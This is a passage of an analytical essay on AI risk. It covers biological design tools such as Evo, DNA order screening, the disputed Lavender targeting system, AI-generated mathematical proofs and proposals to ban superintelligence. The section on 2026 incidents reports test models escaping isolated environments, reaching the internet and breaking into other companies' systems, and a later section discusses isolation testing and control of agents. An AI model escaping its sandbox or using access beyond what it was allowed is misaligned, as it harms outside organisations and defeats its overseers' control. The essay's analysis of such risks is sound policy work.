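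False alarms are another problem. Suppose one order in 100,000 is dangerous, and a program catches 97% of dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million orders, it would flag nine or ten of the ten dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Someone has to follow up each flagged order, which gives a company that screens voluntarily a reason to make its software less sensitive.

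### Models that design genomes

Redesigning one protein is much easier than designing a whole virus, whose genes have to work together. The New York Times (2026) reported in August that researchers at the Arc Institute in California had used AI to design complete viruses that worked.

The researchers trained their model, Evo, on about nine trillion "letters" of DNA. It works somewhat like a chatbot, but it continues DNA sequences instead of sentences. They then trained it further on Phi X-174, a well-studied bacteriophage (a virus that infects only bacteria), and about 15,000 of its relatives.

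Evo generated about 700,000 candidate genomes. The team chose 285 to build, and 16 of these (5.6%) produced working viruses. Some multiplied faster than Phi X-174. Combinations of the new viruses also killed two strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to viruses like Phi X-174, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. Such combinations could eventually help patients whose infections resist antibiotics.

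The designs were not radically new. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that they were more than 90% similar to certain existing viruses. Phi X-174 has only 11 genes, and scientists have studied it for nearly a century. Nobody has shown that the method would work as well for larger or less familiar viruses.

As a precaution, the developers also left out of the training data viruses that infect people and similar viruses that infect other animals, plants and fungi. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) describes the same policy for Evo 2, the latest version. The exclusion had a measurable effect. ScienceBlog reports that in the developers' own tests, Evo 2 did no better than chance at certain tasks involving the excluded viruses.

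However, the institute has publicly released Evo 2's weights, code and training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* found that further training can partly restore abilities that the exclusion removed, so the exclusion protects better against casual users than against a skilled team. It's also unclear how much a model can infer about the excluded viruses from others. Allison Berke of RAND, a research organisation, told Pappas that researchers don't know whether a model would need data on flu viruses to recreate the 1918 pandemic strain or could extrapolate from viruses in general.

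The exclusion was voluntary. A US policy introduced in July 2026 bars certain experiments that would make pathogens more harmful, but the National Institutes of Health told The New York Times that it doesn't prohibit work done only on computers "unless it involves an entity of concern". Unlike smallpox, a virus that has never existed is hard to classify under this exception.

### Ranking biological AI tools by risk

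Evo is one of many such tools. In *Global Risk Index* (2026), Zakaria presents a systematic attempt by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to identify which of them deserve the most attention. The researchers divided the field into eight categories, such as protein engineering, viral vector design and vaccine design. They found 1,131 tools and selected 57 of the most advanced. They then gave each of the 57 a score that combined what it could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily available it was.

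RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results:

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red (high concern) | 13 | 23% |
| Amber (needs case-by-case follow-up) | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

More than 60% of the 13 tools in the red group, or at least eight, are open source. They are already available for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them.

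The 23% applies to the most advanced tools, not to biological AI in general, because the researchers selected the 57 partly for capabilities that someone could misuse. The rating also measures only how much a tool might contribute to harm, not how likely anyone is to misuse it or how much good it does. Several red tools, for example, can predict which mutations would help a pandemic virus escape people's immunity, and vaccine developers need that same prediction to prepare for the next variant. A red rating is therefore a reason to examine a tool more closely, but it doesn't show that the tool does more harm than good.

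### From a design to a weapon

A harmful design is far from a weapon. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* points out that somebody has to turn it into physical DNA, assemble it correctly and test it under the right conditions. These steps take practical skill that a design program doesn't supply. Even the Arc Institute's experts failed with 94% of the genomes they built. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* adds that making large DNA molecules and getting them into living cells is expensive and slow.

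The designs may also be poor. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) summarises a US National Academies report that concluded that biological models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. Researchers have since published working AI-designed viruses, but these don't refute the conclusion, because they are bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and provide no evidence about how a virus would affect a person.

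A simple calculation shows how much the remaining obstacles matter. Suppose an attack requires four steps, starting with a design. Anyone has a 10% chance of producing a good design without AI and a 100% chance with it. At each of the other steps, a novice has a 10% chance of success and an experienced team has a 90% chance.

| | Chance of success without the tool | Chance of success with the tool |
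|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Experienced team** | about 7% | about 73% |

The tool multiplies both chances by ten, but the experienced team accounts for nearly all the added danger. These numbers are invented, and real design tools are much less reliable. The need for laboratory skill is therefore a good reason to worry less about amateurs with narrow design tools, but a weaker reason to worry less about governments or well-funded groups.

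General-purpose models can help with the other steps. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers this the most immediate risk, since chatbots lower barriers by searching the literature and helping people solve practical problems. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its chatbot Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These requests are evidence that people try to misuse chatbots, but they don't show that anyone could have carried out the plan.

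The same technology also helps defenders. Wittmann and colleagues used protein-design software to find the gap in DNA screening, and they needed it to test the fix. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites a biological model that produced a new hypothesis about cancer cells, pointing to a possible route to treatment. An article in *Persuasion* argues that banning systems that could design deadly viruses might also prevent people from developing a universal vaccine against them.

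This is a good argument against banning the tools outright, but a less convincing reason to expect defence to keep up. A vaccine has to be safe for millions of people, and someone has to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, all of which an attacker can skip. Defenders have the advantage mainly where they can act in advance, as they did with the screening software.

### Misuse by institutions

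Unlike a lone poisoner, a government can make its own misuse of AI legal. Aguirre warns in a chapter on the Keep The Future Human site that powerful AI could concentrate power in a few large companies, or in governments that use it to maintain their own control. In either case, the AI would still be under human control, but by a small group whose interests might differ from everyone else's.

One disputed case concerns military targeting. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a machine-learning system called Lavender, which rated people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. They said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023, and that the army knew about 10% of Lavender's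 identifications were wrong. They also said officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was male.

If those figures are right, up to 3,700 people on the list were not militants. One officer would have needed about 206 hours to go through the whole list at that speed.

The Israeli army rejects this account. It says that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without access to the system and the army's records. The lawfulness of the strikes is also disputed, and it depends on much more than the software.

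On both accounts, people made the final decision. If the officers are right, the army had a narrow system, a person who approved each target and an estimate of the error rate, and it chose to accept the errors. Automation bias may explain why an officer approves a wrong target in 20 seconds, but the institution decides how much time the officer has. Training officers better would do little to change that decision. Courts, legislators or journalists might do more if they can find out how the system works.

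### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted access** | The developer keeps the model on its own computers or gives it only to approved users | It stops working once the weights are public |
| **Data exclusion** | The developer leaves dangerous data out of training | Further training can partly undo it |
| **Order screening** | Suppliers check DNA orders before filling them | Some suppliers don't take part, and new kinds of threat are hard to recognise |
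| **Licensing** | A regulator decides who may develop, use or supply something, and can withdraw permission | It depends on enforcement, and rules differ between countries |

Restricted access is the strongest of these for a new model, because the developer can refuse a request or close an account. This makes the period before release valuable, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues for using it to govern biological AI and to test both what a model can already do and what it might be able to do with more data. Aguirre wants strict limits on public release, comparable to those on details of nuclear technology, because people can usually remove the safety measures from an open model. But restricting access also leaves fewer people with powerful models, which makes misuse by institutions harder to prevent.

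Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and his colleagues propose tiers that restrict access to biological data, Pappas reports. The strictest tier would cover data that could teach a model to make a virus spread more easily or resist treatment. The proposal resembles the rules that confine work on Ebola to high-security laboratories. The tiers would keep legitimate research possible and make it harder to retrain an open model.

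Screening DNA orders has an advantage over the other safeguards in biology because it works whichever model produced the design, even an open one that nobody can withdraw. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling on the US to make screening compulsory. The new US policy covers only federally funded science, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend it to everyone else.

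ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34%, so customers could still order from abroad even if every American company screened its orders. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US rules might spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them. That could lead most large companies to screen, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't.

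Order screening also does nothing about chemical weapons or surveillance. Licensing could in principle cover every kind of model, but a government is unlikely to refuse its own army a licence.

### Risks shared with superintelligence

Misuse of narrow models could cause some of the same disasters as loss of control over a superintelligence. An engineered pandemic would be equally deadly whether a person or a superintelligence caused it, so narrowness doesn't limit how severe the harm could be. Either technology could also concentrate power in whoever controls it, and publishing a dangerous model of either kind is irreversible.

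A narrow design tool can be deliberately misused only by a person who wants to do harm and can complete the remaining steps. Police can investigate that person, suppliers can refuse to sell to them, and colleagues can report them. The tool itself won't look for another supplier or resist being switched off. A superintelligent agent with a harmful goal of its own would also have much of the skill needed, and it could plan around the people trying to stop it. DNA screening would still be an obstacle, because the agent would need physical DNA too, but the agent might be far better than any human criminal at persuading a supplier to send it.

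## Whether narrow systems stay narrow and supervised

The limits of a narrow tool protect people only while developers keep building and using narrow tools. Gwern predicted that agents would outcompete such tools because they perform better. Developers might replace a specialist model with a general one, or keep the specialist model and let a general agent decide how to use its output. Replacement has gone furthest in mathematics.

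### General models in mathematics

In 2024 two specialist systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. Its language model suggested extra points and lines to draw, and a rule-based program worked out what followed from them. AlphaProof was trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, but people had to translate the problems into Lean for it. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of that year's six problems, which they were given in ordinary language.

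General models then began to produce research results. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In August a research version of Anthropic's Claude made progress on the distribution of prime numbers, Scientific American reported. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once (different counts range from 377 to 706).

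On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes below any given size strays as little as possible from a known estimate. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve any more of the seven by the end of the year.

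Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge chose the approach, starting from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof depends on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a machine-written draft of the argument, which ran to more than 250,000 pages.

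Nobody can read that much code, but volunteers needed only about a day to check it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they did:

1. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output.
3. Two independent programs compared the theorem he had proved with Mathlib's statement and found that they were identical.
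4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, went through every step.

The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with the checking. That is a sensible precaution when an AI system has written most of the material.

These proof checkers are extremely narrow because they apply fixed rules of logic and learn nothing. General models have replaced specialist ones at finding proofs, but these simple tools still determine whether a proof is accepted. The evaluator in AlphaEvolve plays a similar role.

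Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts of the proof that Claude worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, saying that mathematicians can now start working to understand the proof.

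The other large claims have been checked to very different degrees. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how number theorists worked through OpenAI's proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis and found that it combines well-known ideas in a surprising way. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof about the equations for fluid flow, which came with both a paper and Lean code. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

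| Claim | Announced in 2026 | Checking by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean code probably sound, but it differs from the paper |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (OpenAI) | 6 October | Human experts have unpacked the proof |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, from physics (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof |
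| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Certified in Lean, but no person has read it in full |
| Navier–Stokes, with no outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | No outside check yet |

Gwern's prediction has held up well here on breadth. It's harder to say how far these systems are agents, because Alpöge steered Claude and OpenAI has published little about how its internal system works. It's also unclear how far the skill extends beyond mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models which can solve its hardest problems will still struggle to plan a wedding.

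### Weather and proteins

Specialist models still seem to lead in weather forecasting. The learned models that competed with physics-based forecasts in the autumn 2026 studies, such as AIFS and WeatherNext 2, were all trained on weather data. None of those studies included a general language model, so they don't show that one would do worse, but no forecasting centre described so far relies on one.

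Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that AI does best where it has plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers, as in mathematics, coding and weather. These conditions may explain where AI succeeds, but they can't explain why general models took over in mathematics and not in weather, since both fields meet them.

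A likelier reason is the form of the data. Mathematicians write their arguments in words and symbols, which language models learn from, but atmospheric data comes as grids of numbers. Each six-hour step of a GraphCast forecast contains about 236 million numbers. A language model writing 100 numbers a second would need 27 days to finish one step, so it would do better to run GraphCast.

Protein structure prediction follows the same pattern. AlphaFold3 can do more than AlphaFold2, but the tasks its developers added are all within molecular biology. A specialist model can take on new tasks for years without getting closer to the kind of generality that worries Aguirre.

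### Agents that use specialist models

A general agent can benefit from a model that is good at chemistry without being good at chemistry itself. It writes a request in the specialist model's input format, reads the numbers that come back, and decides what to do next. An agent already helps to run the A-Lab in Berkeley.

In such a system the specialist model stays narrow, but a person no longer reads its output directly. A summary can leave out things that person would have noticed in the raw output. For example, Stokes and colleagues' antibiotic model gave low scores to one list of molecules, a sign that the list held little promise. An agent told to "send the best 200 molecules for testing" could forward the top of that list without mentioning the scores, and the chemist would not know to expect little from it.

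An agent could also help with supervision. It could check whether every new molecule resembles the training data and withhold predictions with low confidence scores. Whether it does so depends on its instructions and how reliably it follows them. The people responsible then have to understand two systems. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, they should be able to interpret a high-risk system's output, which is difficult if they only see an agent's account of it.

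This arrangement is more economical than replacing the specialist model, because a company that already has an accurate model can connect it to an agent in days without retraining it. Gwern's prediction could therefore come true in chemistry or meteorology even if specialist models remain the best at their tasks.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. It later acknowledged that the models had also got into four other services. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists similar cases at two other companies. Claude models reached the internet from external evaluators' test environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and a Meta model hacked another company after someone misconfigured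 a test.

These failures differ in kind from those of a narrow predictor. When Epic's sepsis model was wrong, it produced a misleading number, which a nurse could ignore. Hugging Face wasn't using the agents' model, so it had no output to ignore. The agents had chosen actions that nobody had approved, and they had the skills to carry them out on computers that their developers didn't own. A sepsis model could not have done this even with the same network connection.

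The incidents therefore support the view that combining broad competence with the ability to act is dangerous. They are much weaker evidence about full loss of control, because people found out what had happened and the systems were far from superintelligent.

These incidents do not prove that narrow systems are safe. They include no comparison with narrow systems, and a list of break-ins leaves out the ways narrow models do most of their harm, such as optimizing for the wrong target or being used by someone with bad intentions. The Meta case also began with an ordinary human error. If a bank misconfigured a fraud detector, the detector could freeze thousands of innocent customers' accounts in a night without having any general ability.

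The incidents also show that giving a system a limited task doesn't limit what the system can do. The agents had set tasks inside test environments, but they could do much more than anyone had asked of them, and the barrier around the test was the only safeguard against their using those other abilities.

### What people would lose without general systems

Aguirre answers, in a chapter on the Keep The Future Human site, that people "may lose surprisingly little". He points out that companies have barely begun to exploit existing AI, and that many of the most capable scientific models are narrow and need comparatively little computing power. In medicine, he would rather give existing biologists and chemists better tools than replace them with genius-level AIs in a data center. He accepts that cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback.

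People would lose far more under a policy that allowed only narrow models than under Aguirre's proposal, which would still allow general systems at a human level and general "oracles" that only answer questions. General models produced nearly all of the mathematics of 2026, which gives some idea of the size of the loss.

Even in that case, the loss might only have been a delay. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. A proof of the hypothesis also has no immediate practical use, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

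In medicine, the dispute is about what limits the speed of progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Mukunda is sceptical, because a cancer drug needs experiments on living bodies that take years to respond. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, where the scientists at Los Alamos accounted for 4% of the cost and the plants that made uranium and plutonium for 80%. The time it takes to get from a protein structure to an approved drug suggests that he is right about the trials. But more than 90% of drug candidates that enter trials never reach the market, so a system that chose much better candidates could save a lot of time without shortening any trial.

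The article in Persuasion objects more broadly that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Besides a universal vaccine, its author mentions protection from asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and the collapse of food supplies. He would regulate AI through government standards and testing rather than ban it.

Some arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Let D be the number of lives a year that general AI would save beyond what narrow tools could, T the number of years of waiting, and N the number of people alive. Let p be the amount by which waiting lowers the chance that AI kills everyone, and q the amount by which it raises the chance that something else does. Counting only people alive today, waiting saves more lives if

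(p − q)N > DT

Suppose general AI would save an extra million lives a year and the wait lasts 20 years. Waiting would then forgo saving 20 million lives, or 0.25% of about 8 billion people, so it is the better choice if p − q is more than 0.25 percentage points. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher quoted by CBS News, puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at over 10%. If waiting halved a 10% risk, p would be 5 points, twenty times the threshold. On the *Persuasion* article's view, p would be close to zero and q well above it, so waiting would be the worse choice at any plausible value of D.

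So the two sides could agree completely about the medical benefits and still disagree about a ban. The figure for D matters much less than whether superintelligence is dangerous and whether general AI is needed to counter other threats.

Aguirre adds that people can always build general AI later, once it's safe, and that almost everyone will still get the rewards. This is a strong argument for humanity as a whole, but anyone who dies during the wait would miss those rewards. The argument depends on researchers using the time well and on no country continuing development in secret.

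### Where proposals draw the line

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It defines superintelligence with a very high threshold, which neither AlphaFold2 nor any general model in use today meets. The weakness of such a threshold is that developers might not know they were about to cross it.

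Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set a much lower threshold in the US bill they unveiled in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. It also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but in November Sanders urged what he called the new Democratic majority to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams.

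The summary mentions no exemption for narrow systems. The ban hardly needs one, because a model that only predicts protein structures doesn't match people across a broad range of tasks, but the pause might, since the summary doesn't define "advanced AI". An international treaty could explicitly exempt narrow systems, but negotiators would have to define "narrow", and companies would have a reason to call their products narrow.

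A large general language model that a company sets up only to prove theorems would be a borderline case. The model receives a statement in Lean, writes a proof, and sends the proof to a checker. It has no internet access.

**A limit on computing power** is the easiest to enforce, because inspectors can count chips without knowing what a model can do. A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a language model is

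training ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. With 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, that comes to 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A cap of 5 × 10²⁴ would rule the theorem prover out, however harmless its use. The company could get under the cap with half as many weights and then let the model think for longer. Running a model takes about 2 operations per weight for each token, so a search that generated 10 trillion tokens would need another 10²⁴ operations, none of which a cap on training would count. A cap would also do nothing about small dangerous models, such as the drug-design program that proposed likely poisons.

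**A limit on tasks** could apply to a system's use or to its abilities. The theorem prover is narrow in its use but general in its abilities, because the same weights could discuss medicine or write a phishing email as soon as someone changed the software around them. The phrase "can easily be modified" in the US bill seems aimed at this kind of case, and would probably make the prover illegal if the original model was. Judging by abilities seems better, since changing the instructions takes minutes. Mathematics is also less self-contained than it looks. *Understanding AI* suggests that the skills that solved the Riemann hypothesis may resemble those needed to improve AI models.

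**A limit on autonomy** fits the theorem prover best. The prover can affect the world only through proofs, and a fixed program checks each one. But the company has to show that the isolation works, and isolation failed in the 2026 incidents. The company could run tests to give the kind of guarantee that Aguirre requires. If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show at that level that the prover escapes in fewer than one run in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 runs without an escape. The result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials.

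Aguirre hopes to replace such testing with mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut a program down. General models that write long Lean proofs may make this much more practical than it was when he suggested it. However, that claim would be hard to state formally, because the statement would have to describe the computer, the network and the person. By contrast, experts had agreed on how to write down the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it.
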